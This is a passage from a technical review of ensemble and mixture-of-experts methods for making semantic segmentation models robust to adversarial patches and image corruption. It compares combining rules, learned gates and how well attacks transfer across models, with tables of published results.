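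These calculations use the healthy member's output on the attacked image. A joint attack can also target that member, and can make the ensemble mislabel a pixel that the member still labels correctly. At w = 0.6, reducing the healthy member's margin from 0.80 to 0.60 is enough if the other member is certain of the wrong class.

Giving one member more weight protects against the other member's mistakes but makes its own mistakes harder to correct. In the proposed pair, the convolutional network needs the larger weight for the ensemble to resist attacks that fool the SegFormer. Suppose noise makes the convolutional network give building 0.85 and road 0.10, while the SegFormer correctly gives road 0.88 and building 0.08. With equal weights, the ensemble correctly predicts road, by 0.49 to 0.465. If the convolutional network has the weight of 0.6 that corrected the attacked pixel, the ensemble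 wrongly predicts building, by 0.542 to 0.412.

At that weight, the SegFormer needs a margin 1.5 times the convolutional network's lead for the wrong class, so it can't correct a mistake with a lead above 0.67, even at full confidence. No fixed weight lets each member correct the other's confident mistakes, since each would need more than half of the total weight. The pair can therefore work only if at least one member usually has low confidence when it is wrong. Tests that vary γ on real models measure how often this happens. A learned gate is meant to avoid the conflict by changing the weights for each input.

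### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

The same problem arises in image classification, where models trained to resist attacks are usually less accurate on clean images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) averages the probabilities of such a robust classifier with those of a standard one that is accurate but easily fooled. The robust classifier has a fixed weight α, and the paper also studies a version with learned weights.

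They prove that the mixture keeps the robust classifier's label under any attack within a given size limit if two conditions hold. The weight α must be at least 0.5, and the robust classifier must keep its label with a margin of at least (1 − α)/α on every image the attacker could produce. Without further assumptions about the standard classifier, no smaller margin would suffice. The proof uses only the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it also applies to a single pixel in a segmentation model.

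The second condition is hard to check, because the attacker can produce a vast number of images. Bai and colleagues therefore also give a guarantee for classifiers whose probabilities are known to change slowly. If no class probability can change by more than L per unit of change to the image, the label is safe up to a change of size

(margin on the clean image − (1 − α)/α) / 2L.

With a clean margin of 0.9 and α = 0.8, the guaranteed range is 0.325/L. The robust classifier alone would be safe up to 0.45/L, so mixing reduces the range by more than a quarter. Ordinary segmentation models can't offer a useful guarantee of this kind against changes to the whole image, because tiny changes reduced an ordinary DeepLabV3's accuracy to zero.

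Whether mixing helps in practice depends on how confident the classifiers are when they are right and when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured this confidence for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy and the average gap between the probabilities of the top two classes.

| Classifier | Images | Accuracy | Gap when right | Gap when wrong |
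|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Standard | attacked | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust | clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust | attacked | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |

Under attack, the standard classifier makes its mistakes with almost full confidence, which is close to the worst case in the derivation above. But when the robust classifier is right under attack, its median gap is 0.933, well above the 0.67 needed at α = 0.6. On clean images, the robust classifier's mistakes have an average gap of 0.434, so the standard classifier can often correct them even with the smaller weight. The mixture's accuracy under a joint attack rose sharply as α passed 0.5, as the margin condition implies, going from near zero to more than 30 percent, about two thirds of what the robust classifier achieved alone.

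A mixture of two larger networks reached about 92.5 percent on clean images and 50 percent under attack. A single network trained with attacks whose strength was adjusted to each image reached 89.2 percent on clean images and 53.7 percent under attack. The mixture's advantage was that changing α shifted the balance between clean and attacked performance without retraining.

Bai and colleagues also found that averaging probabilities gave a better trade-off than averaging scores. The results for sound and video models seem to conflict with this, but those tests included no attack designed to make one member fail completely. *E-SMAD* (2026), another defence for image classifiers, averages scores and argues that this preserves differences in confidence and makes the ensemble less sensitive to small perturbations. Its members are all student models trained as part of the defence, so it has no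 easily fooled standard classifier among them. Averaging probabilities limits each member's influence, which is a strong reason to use it for a pair in which the attacker is expected to defeat one member.

A later method, *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), widens the difference in confidence that makes mixing work. It replaces the standard classifier's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. This makes that classifier more decisive on clean images and does little harm under attack, where it was already almost certain. The method then transforms the robust classifier's scores so that large leads grow and small ones shrink, which rarely changes the predicted label. The transformation's three parameters are found by trying 512 combinations, and neither network needs retraining.

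To choose α, they attack the robust classifier on a sample of images and record its margins on the images it still classifies correctly. For CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, they find the margin q that 98.5 percent of these images exceed and set α = 1/(1 + q). If q is 0.25, for example, α is 0.8. The table shows the relative change in error rate compared with the robust classifier alone, under attacks adapted to the mixture.

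| Dataset | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −28.5% | +4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | −31.7% | +1.5% |
| ImageNet | −12.1% | +2.6% |

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.86 percentage points, while accuracy under attack fell by only 0.87. The same way of choosing the weight could work for segmentation. Recording DeepLabV3's margins at attacked pixels would show what share of those pixels each value of γ protects, without running the SegFormer.

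There are two reasons to expect a less favourable trade-off from the segmentation pair. First, *MixedNUTS* assumes that the standard classifier is right on every clean image that the robust one gets right. For natural damage, the equivalent would be that the SegFormer is right wherever the convolutional network is, but DeepLabV3-MobileNet scored slightly higher than both SegFormers inside heavy snow. Second, Bai and colleagues found the helpful pattern of confidence only in classifiers trained for robustness. DeepLabV3 was not trained this way, and its resistance to localized attacks is weak evidence of how confident it is when noise makes it wrong.

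### Comparisons of rules in segmentation

The studies that compare combining rules on segmentation models measure accuracy without any attack, so they can show which rule labels ordinary images best but not which one best limits the influence of a model that an attack has fooled.

In *Efficient Self-Ensemble for Semantic Segmentation*, Bousselham, Thibault and colleagues (2021) attach four decoders to one backbone. Each decoder turns features at a different scale into class scores. On ADE20K, with a ResNet-50 backbone, the individual decoders scored mIoUs of 42.9, 42.1, 41.4 and 38.2. Five ways of merging their predictions gave very different results.

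| Merging rule | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Learned attention between neighbouring scales | 44.5 |
| Mean | 44.4 |
| Product | 40.28 |
| Majority vote | 39.89 |
| Learned attention for each scale separately | 39.7 |

The mean beat the best single decoder by 1.5 points, while the product and the vote did worse than that decoder. One learned method did slightly better than the mean, but Bousselham and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the extra complexity.

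These differences may be larger than for separately trained models, because Bousselham and colleagues trained the decoders together and applied an additional loss to the merged prediction. If they merged by averaging during training, as they do by default, the decoders learned to work well when averaged. Their "majority vote" weights each decoder's vote by that decoder's confidence in its top class, so one confident decoder can outvote two unsure ones.

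Kuiry and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, SegNet, PSPNet and Tiramisu, on two small collections of outdoor scenes. They compared their own combination rule, which accounts for dependence between the networks' outputs, with a weighted mean of probabilities and a majority vote. If two networks nearly always make the same mistakes on poles, their agreement that something is a pole should count for less than agreement between independent networks.

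Their rule estimates, from labelled images, how likely the members' probabilities for class k are to occur together at pixels that really belong to k. It multiplies this by how common the class is. For L members, the joint density is

f(p₁, …, p_L) = c(F₁(p₁), …, F_L(p_L)) · f₁(p₁) · … · f_L(p_L),

where fᵢ describes how often member i outputs each probability, and Fᵢ(pᵢ) is the share of its outputs at or below pᵢ. The function c, the density of what statisticians call a copula, describes the dependence between members and equals 1 everywhere if they are independent. Kuiry and colleagues fit five standard types of copula and keep the best one for each class. On the CamVid street scenes, this was one type for road and sidewalk and another for cars and pedestrians.

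| Images and networks | Best member | Weighted mean | Vote | Class-specific copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid, all three | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.672 |
| CamVid, PSPNet and Tiramisu | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| ICCV09, all three | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.511 | 0.548 |
| ICCV09, SegNet and PSPNet | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.550 |

On CamVid, the mean and the vote of all three networks both had a lower mIoU than PSPNet alone, probably because SegNet scored only 0.418. Leaving SegNet out raised the mean rule's mIoU by 0.038, slightly more than the difference between the mean and the copula. On ICCV09, the weak network was Tiramisu, and leaving it out again helped every rule. Choosing networks of similar quality therefore mattered at least as much as choosing the rule.

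The copula's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. On CamVid, its mIoU for all three networks matches its published result for SegNet and Tiramisu alone to six decimal places, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The rule needs labelled images to fit c. Noise or an attack would change how the members' outputs vary together, so a copula fitted to undamaged images might give the wrong weight to their agreement.

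Elsewhere, the differences between rules are smaller. *More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) combined three backbones to segment new kinds of objects from a few examples, and compared voting on the networks' final predictions with merging their internal features. Voting scored 0.018 mIoU higher on one dataset and 0.002 lower on the other.

The choice of measure can decide which rule looks best. *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) used ensembles to label the arteries in X-ray images of the heart. A plain vote had a Dice score of 0.479 and a mean of probabilities had 0.475, a difference well within the uncertainty. On clDice, which measures how well thin, branching structures stay connected, the mean scored 0.815, the best single model 0.810 and the vote 0.801. A vote might likewise lose poles and distant pedestrians in a street scene.

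## Weights chosen by a learned gate

No fixed weight lets each member of a pair correct the other's confident mistakes. In the earlier examples, an attack made the SegFormer mislabel one pixel, and noise made the convolutional network mislabel another. With a weight of 0.8 on the convolutional network at the attacked pixel and 0.3 at the noisy one, the ensemble would correctly label both pixels as road, by 0.70 to 0.26 and 0.65 to 0.31. A gate is a small network trained to set such weights for each input. An ensemble with a gate is called a mixture of experts, and its members are the experts.

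### How a gate sets the weights

The formula is the weighted mean again, except that the weights now depend on the image x:

p(k) = Σ wᵢ(x) · pᵢ(k).

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) uses complete segmentation networks as experts. The gate passes features from a late layer of each expert through one convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a softmax turns the results into weights. The simple version of the gate outputs one weight per expert. The class-wise version outputs one weight per expert for each class, which makes 76 weights for two experts and 38 classes. It can therefore give more weight to one expert for trucks and to the other for pedestrians. Some versions add a convolutional layer that adjusts the merged scores before the final softmax.

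The experts are trained first and stay frozen while the gate trains. Because the gate uses their features, every expert still has to run on every image, so the mixture takes slightly more computation than a plain average. The term "mixture of experts" often refers to a different design, in which the experts are small layers inside one network and the gate saves computation by activating only a few of them.

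### Weights that vary by pixel

Both of these gates apply the same weights across the whole image. This fails if snow covers the left half and an adversarial patch is on the right, because each half needs a different expert. A pixel-wise gate instead outputs a map of weights for each expert.

*MoE-SPNet* (Fu, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned gate that weights four experts. The experts are branches of a single network that collect context at different distances. The gate applies two small convolutional layers to the branches' class predictions to score each branch at each position. Softmax then turns the scores at each position into weights.

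When the experts and the gate are trained together, the choice of loss affects whether the experts specialize. Suppose the true value is 1, two experts output 0.5 and 1.5, and their weights are equal. The squared error of the combined output is 0, so this loss gives neither expert a gradient to learn from. The weighted average of the experts' own squared errors is 0.25, and minimizing it trains each expert to be accurate on the cases where the gate gives it a high weight. Fu and colleagues use the first kind of loss plus a weakened term of the second kind.

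Other systems use local weights. *A Foundation Model for Brain Lesion Segmentation with Mixture of Modality Experts* (2024) combines whole networks, each specialized in one type of brain scan, and weights them separately at every point of the scan. *DGSeg* (2026) locally weights two branches of a segmentation model. In one example, a branch outlines the wrong truck, and the gate shifts weight to the other branch in that area. *Self-Supervised Model Adaptation for Multimodal Semantic Segmentation* (2018) merges features from different sensors, using weights that depend on the object class, the position and the scene, and argues that this makes the system tolerant of missing depth values. None of the three is designed to resist an attacker.

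Two robotics studies test more directly whether a system can find the damaged part of an image. *REDACT* (2026), a method for walking robots with depth cameras, flags a cell of the image when that cell's prediction differs too much from the median prediction of the other cells. The study measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a damaged image gets more flags than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.95 for simulated vines in front of the camera and 0.94 for patches of missing depth, but only 0.51 for Gaussian noise, probably because the noise shifts the median along with the individual predictions. Disagreement between cells may therefore detect localized damage better than damage to the whole image.

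Locating damaged regions doesn't guarantee that removing them will improve the result. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026) studies vehicles that share camera features on a common map. In one test, it corrupted one vehicle's cameras and then deleted the map cells whose features scored as most unusual. The score located the affected cells fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, but in all eight combinations of damage and severity, deleting those cells gave worse object detection than deleting cells at random. With moderate excess brightness, average precision was 53.0 with nothing deleted, 50.8 with random deletion and 44.4 with deletion by score. Cells that contain vehicles may also look unusual. An oracle that compared each frame with its undamaged version beat random deletion every time, so a better damage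 detector would help. A segmentation pair might also suffer less from a wrong choice, since the gate would replace one prediction with another instead of deleting it.

### Urban and highway experts

Pavlitska and colleagues tested their gates under attack on A2D2, an Audi dataset of driving images with 38 classes. They trained one expert on 6,132 urban images, the other on 6,132 highway images, and a baseline network of the same design on both sets. The test set contains 2,842 images, half urban and half highway.

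The attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255. The one-step attack changes each colour value once, and the ten-step attack makes ten smaller changes. The universal attack computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every test image. All three are white-box attacks on the whole model, including the gate. The table gives mIoU for experts built on DeepLabv3+.

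| Model | Clean | One step | Ten steps | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Urban expert | 42.5 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Highway expert | 20.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean of both experts | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Maximum of both experts | 40.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Simple gate | 42.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Simple gate, added layer | 43.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Class-wise gate | 44.4 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
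| Class-wise gate, added layer | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

On clean images, averaging the experts scored eight points lower than using the urban expert alone, because the highway expert had never trained on city streets but received half the weight everywhere. Every gate avoided this loss, and the class-wise gates beat the urban expert by almost two points. But distinguishing a highway from a city street is an easy task for a gate. With another architecture, FRRN, the baseline, a single network trained on all the images, did nearly as well as the best gate, scoring 50.3 against 50.9.

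The class-wise gate with the added layer has the best score under both the one-step and the ten-step attack. It loses 93.7 percent of its mIoU in the ten-step attack, against 97.4 percent for the baseline, and Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that mixtures are more robust in most cases. But its remaining mIoU of 2.8 is near-total failure, no more useful to a car than the baseline's 1.0. Relative loss again makes a poor model look robust, since the highway expert lost only 67 percent in the one-step attack, less than any gated mixture.

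Under the universal attack the order reverses, and all four gated mixtures score below the baseline with both architectures. The class-wise gate with the added layer, for example, falls to 1.1, against the baseline's 3.6. The added layer doesn't reliably help either, since with FRRN it slightly lowered the one-step scores.

This experiment provides little evidence about a pair of models with opposite weaknesses. Its experts share an architecture and differ in the roads they trained on, so nothing suggests that an attack on one would leave the other unaffected. The attacks also covered the whole image rather than one region.

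A gate is useful only if it can learn from the image which expert to prefer. In a later study, *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) used experts that had nothing to specialize in, because all were DeepLabv3+ networks trained on Cityscapes from different random starts. The gated mixture scored lower than a plain average of the experts: 0.628 against 0.640 mIoU with two experts, and 0.635 against 0.639 with ten.

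### Experts for different kinds of damage

Experts can also specialize in conditions instead of places. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) chose, for each image, between a clear-weather segmentation model and one adapted to fog. On a mixed set of clear and foggy scenes, this beat using either model alone. The fog model had become less accurate on clear scenes, so it couldn't replace the clear-weather model. In *LiDSeg*, however, one encoder shared across fog, rain, snow and night beat experts trained for single conditions by up to 12 mIoU points on night scenes.

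The closest precedent for covering both natural damage and attacks comes from image classification. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines ResNet-18 networks trained on clean photographs, on attacked ones, and on photographs with synthetic fog or snow. The gate, another ResNet-18, takes the image and outputs one weight per expert. It was trained together with the experts' last layers on attacks computed against the whole mixture. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and the attack expert was trained on attacks of this kind.

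| Images | Clean expert | Attack expert | Fog expert | Snow expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| Attacked | 0.0 | 48.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40.9 |
| Fog | 40.3 | 16.8 | 88.4 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Snow | 32.1 | 34.4 | 48.6 | 82.7 | 62.0 |

The mixture never scores below 40.9, while each expert fails badly on at least one kind of image. It also beats both single networks trained on all these kinds of damage at once, the better of which scored 69.9 on clean images, 37.4 under attack, 60.8 in fog and 53.0 in snow. But it falls well short of the specialists, even though its gate was trained on exactly the damage it was tested on. By the standard that Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues set for their pair, the mixture's error would be 15 percent under attack, 26 percent in fog and 25 percent in snow. It also loses 12 points on clean images. These results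 are for small photographs with damage across the whole frame.

*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, December 2025) concentrates on attacks and has no weather experts. It combines nine ResNet-18 networks: one trained on clean images, four on one-step attacks and four on multi-step attacks. It then trains the experts and gate together on attacks of varying strength. On CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 91.2 percent on clean images and 64.2 percent under a 100-step attack with a limit of 8/255. A single ResNet-18 trained on attacks scored 88.0 and 58.1 percent, about three and six points lower.

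The figure of 64 percent is probably too high. In the same test, a ResNet-18 with no defence kept 37 percent accuracy, whereas the one in the table above kept none under an attack with the same limit. The 100-step attack must have been much weaker than an attack with those settings should be. The design also doesn't carry over directly to street scenes. Its gate feeds every colour value of a 32 by 32 photograph into a layer of 1,024 units. For a full Cityscapes image, that layer alone would need 6.4 billion weights.

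### Misleading the gate

A gate gives the attacker something else to aim at. Let two experts give a class the probabilities f₁ and f₂, with weights p and 1 − p. A small change to the image then changes the output by about

p · Δf₁ + (1 − p) · Δf₂ + Δp · (f₁ − f₂).

The last term exists only because the weights can change. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analyse it for a softmax gate, where Δp equals p(1 − p) times the change in the difference between the gate's two scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the weights are equal and about 0.01 when one expert has 99 percent of the weight. A mixture is therefore most fragile where the weights are nearly equal and the experts' predictions differ.

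This weakness did little damage in Puigcerver and colleagues' own experiments. They attacked image classifiers with 32 small experts in each layer, and in one layer the sets of experts selected before and after the attack overlapped by only about half. The classifiers still withstood attacks better than an ordinary transformer of the same basic design. The researchers infer that experts near the gate's boundary give similar outputs, so switching between them has little effect.

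A SegFormer and a convolutional network chosen for opposite weaknesses don't have that protection, because the pair is useful where they disagree. At the noisy pixel from the start of this section, the label stays correct only while the convolutional network's weight is below about 0.52. An attacker who raised it from 0.3 to 0.52 would change the label from road to building without changing either network's output. Limiting the gate so that the convolutional network's weight stays at 0.6 or more would give the same protection as a fixed weight of 0.6, but the gate could no longer correct the noisy pixel.

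In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately attacked the gate, the experts and the whole model in a CIFAR-10 mixture with four ResNet-18 experts. They had not trained any part of the model on attacks.

| Target | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Gate only | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| Experts only | 3.1 | 3.0 |
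| Whole mixture | 52.5 | 14.3 |

PGD is the usual multi-step attack, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of several attacks. The experts were clearly the weaker part, though attacking the gate alone still caused a 37-point drop. Some of that drop may come from the experts, which received the same altered image. An attacker with full access could always use the perturbation aimed at the experts, which leaves 3 percent, so the 52.5 percent under PGD in the last row reflects a failed search rather than a robust model. Meymani and Razavi-Far relied on PGD and its variants, which is another reason to doubt their result.

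Training on attacks protects the experts but can leave the gate vulnerable. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a video classifier trained this way. A conventional attack on its gate left accuracy above 42 percent. Attacks designed for the gate reduced accuracy sharply, and the most effective one steered each video to the least confident expert. Zhang and colleagues propose also training the expert with the second-highest weight to resist attacks, so that forcing the gate to switch experts does less harm.

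Natural damage can mislead a gate. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (Wu, 2026) presents a detector that combines colour and infrared images. Its gate receives seven statistics that describe how well the two images agree. On blurred images, the gate gave 62 percent of the weight to an expert meant for damaged input. When Wu replaced the statistics with those of clean images and left everything else unchanged, that weight fell to 26 percent and the detection score fell by 2.5 points. When one sensor's image was missing, the same swap lowered the score by 4.2 points. The statistics describe the whole image, so damage to a small region might barely change them, which would have much the same effect as the swap.

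A gate may not spread its weight more evenly among the experts when a scene is unfamiliar. On A2D2, Pavlitska and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal and zero when one expert has all the weight. The entropy hardly differed between familiar roads and a set of ambiguous scenes absent from the training data. Disagreement between the experts was more informative. Under 19 kinds of artificial corruption, it indicated wrongly labelled areas more reliably than the uncertainty of a plain average did. A vehicle could use that disagreement as a warning even when the gate's weights give none.

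### Passing one model's output to the next

Sequential ensembling learns how to combine models without any weights. Khirodkar, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Ensembling for Semantic Segmentation*, train a first network as usual, freeze it, and give its probability map to a second network along with the image. At several depths, small added modules use the map to rescale and shift the second network's features X, position by position:

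X′ = σ · X + β,

where σ and β are computed from the first network's probabilities. The second network can thus learn to correct the first one's typical mistakes. On Cityscapes, with a small version of a convolutional network called HRNet, two networks in sequence did better than fifteen combined by any fixed rule.

| Method | Networks | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 76.2 |
| Mean | 2 | 77.1 |
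| Mean | 15 | 77.8 |
| Majority vote | 15 | 76.9 |
| Mean weighted by confidence | 15 | 78.0 |
| Sequence | 2 | 78.9 |

The advantage shrinks with stronger networks. For DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, a single network scored 80.9, the mean of two 81.1 and the sequence 81.5. The second network also can't process an image until the first has finished, although a system short of time can stop after the first and use its labels.

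These tests used undamaged images. Under attack, the sequence has a drawback that averaging lacks, because the last network alone produces the final labels. If that network is a SegFormer and an attack fools it, no weight limits its influence, even if the convolutional network before it was confident and correct. Reversing the order would expose the output to the convolutional network's errors under noise. Training the second network on damaged images and the first network's mistakes on them might teach it when to keep the earlier labels, but, like a gate, it would have to recognize damage it had never seen.

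## Whether one attack can fool every model in the ensemble

Combining rules and gates help against an attack mainly at pixels that at least one member still labels correctly. How often this appears to happen differs greatly between experiments with transfer attacks, which are computed on one model, and those with joint attacks, which are computed on all of them.

### Patches computed on one model

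Shekhar and colleagues computed seven patches of 200 by 200 pixels, each designed to fool one of seven segmentation networks. Six of the networks are convolutional, including a large, a medium and a small PIDNet, and the seventh is a SegFormer. The researchers computed the patches on the Cityscapes training images, pasted each one into the centre of the validation images and tested every network against every patch. A square of random noise served as a control. The table gives mIoU, with each network's score on its own patch in bold.

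| Patch computed for | PIDNet-L | PIDNet-M | PIDNet-S | ICNet | BiSeNetV1 | BiSeNetV2 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (random noise) | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.656 | 0.711 | 0.684 | 0.812 |
| PIDNet-L | **0.791** | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.656 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.810 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.898 | **0.732** | 0.863 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.898 | 0.862 | **0.779** | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
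| ICNet | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.865 | **0.620** | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.899 | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.655 | **0.651** | 0.684 | 0.810 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.655 | 0.712 | **0.299** | 0.811 |
| SegFormer | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.714 | 0.686 | **0.449** |

The patch computed for SegFormer cuts SegFormer's mIoU from 0.812 to 0.449 but leaves PIDNet-L at 0.900. The patch computed for BiSeNetV2 cuts BiSeNetV2 from 0.684 to 0.299 and leaves SegFormer at 0.811. Across all 42 combinations of a patch and a network it wasn't computed for, no network loses more than 0.0023 mIoU compared with random noise.

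Some of the patches had little effect to transfer because they were weak even against their own model. ICNet, for example, lost only 0.035 to its own patch. But the patches for BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer were strong and still didn't transfer. Even the three PIDNets, which share a design, withstood each other's patches. These results are no particular reason to pair a convolutional network with a transformer, since two PIDNets of different sizes would have done just as well against a patch computed on one of them.

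Other patches do transfer. *SwitchPatch* (2025) tests patches whose goal the attacker can switch, on DeepLabV3 and two transformers, SegFormer and SETR. Patches transferred between the two transformers succeeded 47 to 60 percent of the time, and those transferred between DeepLabV3 and SegFormer, the two architectures in the proposed pair, succeeded 28 to 37 percent of the time. Success here means that the attack reached its goal, so these rates aren't directly comparable with losses in mIoU.

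Weak transfer in one experiment may reflect the attack as much as the networks. According to *SegTrans* (2025), existing attacks transfer poorly between segmentation models, partly because the models use context in different ways. The paper presents an attack that transfers significantly better across four models on Cityscapes and another dataset, without more computation.

Even consistently weak transfer between networks would protect an ensemble only from an attacker who ignores some of its members. Keeping the networks secret offers limited protection, because many systems start from public weights. Shekhar and colleagues, for example, downloaded six of their seven networks already trained on Cityscapes. An attacker who can't get the exact members can compute a patch on similar networks.

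### A patch computed on two models

With OmniPatch, Aggarwal and colleagues computed one patch on a SegFormer and PIDNet-S together, then tested it on four convolutional networks that they hadn't used to design it. They compared it with the PIDNet-S patch from Shekhar and colleagues. Of the positions they tried, their own patch did the most damage on or near poles, the class their SegFormer was least certain about.

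| Network | Clean | Random noise | PIDNet-S patch, centre | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, near poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S (used to compute the patch) | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.730 |
| SegFormer (used to compute the patch) | 0.743 | 0.743 | not tested | 0.731 | 0.678 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.753 |
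| BiSeNetV1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.669 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.604 |

Near poles, OmniPatch lowers PIDNet-L from 0.904 to 0.753 and BiSeNetV2 from 0.691 to 0.604. The fairest comparison with the PIDNet-S patch is at the centre position, where both patches cover the same part of the scene. Compared with random noise, OmniPatch lowers the scores of the four unseen networks by 0.037 to 0.045 there, while the PIDNet-S patch lowers them by about 0.001 at most. Computing a patch on two different networks clearly helped it transfer, though the damage at the centre is still modest.

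Some of the additional damage near poles may come from covering them. A random-noise patch in that position would show how much, but the study doesn't report one, and its noise scores nearly match those Shekhar and colleagues got at the centre. Each of the 19 classes contributes at most 1/19, or 0.053, to mIoU, so losing every pole couldn't explain the whole difference of 0.102 between the two positions on PIDNet-L. But the patch may also hide traffic signs and lights, which often hang on poles.

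A patch that has to fool two networks does less damage to each. With the patch at the centre, PIDNet-S's score drops by 0.036 under OmniPatch and by 0.086 under a patch computed for it alone. The difference is larger for SegFormer, whose score drops by 0.012 under OmniPatch but dropped by 0.363 under its own patch in the earlier study. That comparison is rough because Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink the images for SegFormer to save memory. They also found that the two networks often push the search in conflicting directions. Adding a term that rewards agreement lowered PIDNet-L's score from 0.787 to 0.753 for the patch near the poles. A larger patch can make up for some of the lost damage. One that covers 7.6 percent of the image, four times the original area, reduces PIDNet-L to 0.646 and BiSeNetV2 to 0.502.

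Neither study combined the networks' outputs, and mIoU doesn't measure whether the networks fail on the same pixels, so the results can't show how an ensemble would perform.

### Had the PIDNets already seen the test images?

The PIDNet scores in both studies look too high. *PIDNet* (Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya, 2022) reports mIoUs of 0.788, 0.801 and 0.809 for the small, medium and large versions on the Cityscapes validation images. Aggarwal and colleagues report 0.870, 0.868 and 0.904 on undamaged images, and the random-noise scores of Shekhar and colleagues are almost as high.

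The networks had probably been trained on the validation images. The official *PIDNet* repository offers one set of weights for the Cityscapes validation set and another for the test set, and PIDNet's designers trained the test-set networks on the training and validation images together. Shekhar and colleagues don't state which weights they downloaded, but the test-set weights would explain the scores.

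Networks are usually more confident on images they were trained on, so the patches may have lowered these PIDNets' scores less than they would have on new street images. This affects the size of the losses more than the comparison between patches, since each network was tested on the same images with every patch. The two BiSeNets' scores, which aren't suspiciously high, also fell far more with OmniPatch than with the PIDNet-S patch.

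### Joint transfer in other tasks

In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) examined why attacks on image classifiers transfer poorly between different architectures. For each model, they computed how a small change to each pixel would affect its error. The results were similar between models with similar architectures but very different between convolutional networks and transformers, so a change that harms one kind may do nothing to the other. They then used two small convolutional networks and two small transformers together to compute changes to the whole image, giving more weight to the models whose changes transferred best. On CIFAR-10, these changes fooled unseen models of both kinds over 15 percentage points more often than those from an earlier joint method.

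Patches against object detectors transfer more easily than those of Shekhar and colleagues. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* measures mean average precision, a score for how well a detector finds and classifies objects. The SSD detector scored 56.2 with random noise pasted on the objects. An existing patch computed on another detector, YOLOv5, lowered this to 37.5, and a patch computed on both YOLOv5 and a third detector, Faster R-CNN, lowered it to 32.1. Adding the second detector increased the damage, but the patch computed on YOLOv5 alone already caused most of it. These patches may transfer more easily because they sit directly on the objects the detector has to find, whereas a segmentation patch has to affect pixels elsewhere.

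### Choosing a model at random

The closest precedent for attacking a transformer and a convolutional network together also comes from image classification. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) combines a large vision transformer with BiT, a large convolutional network. For each image, the system picks one of the two models at random and uses that model's label, rather than merging their outputs.

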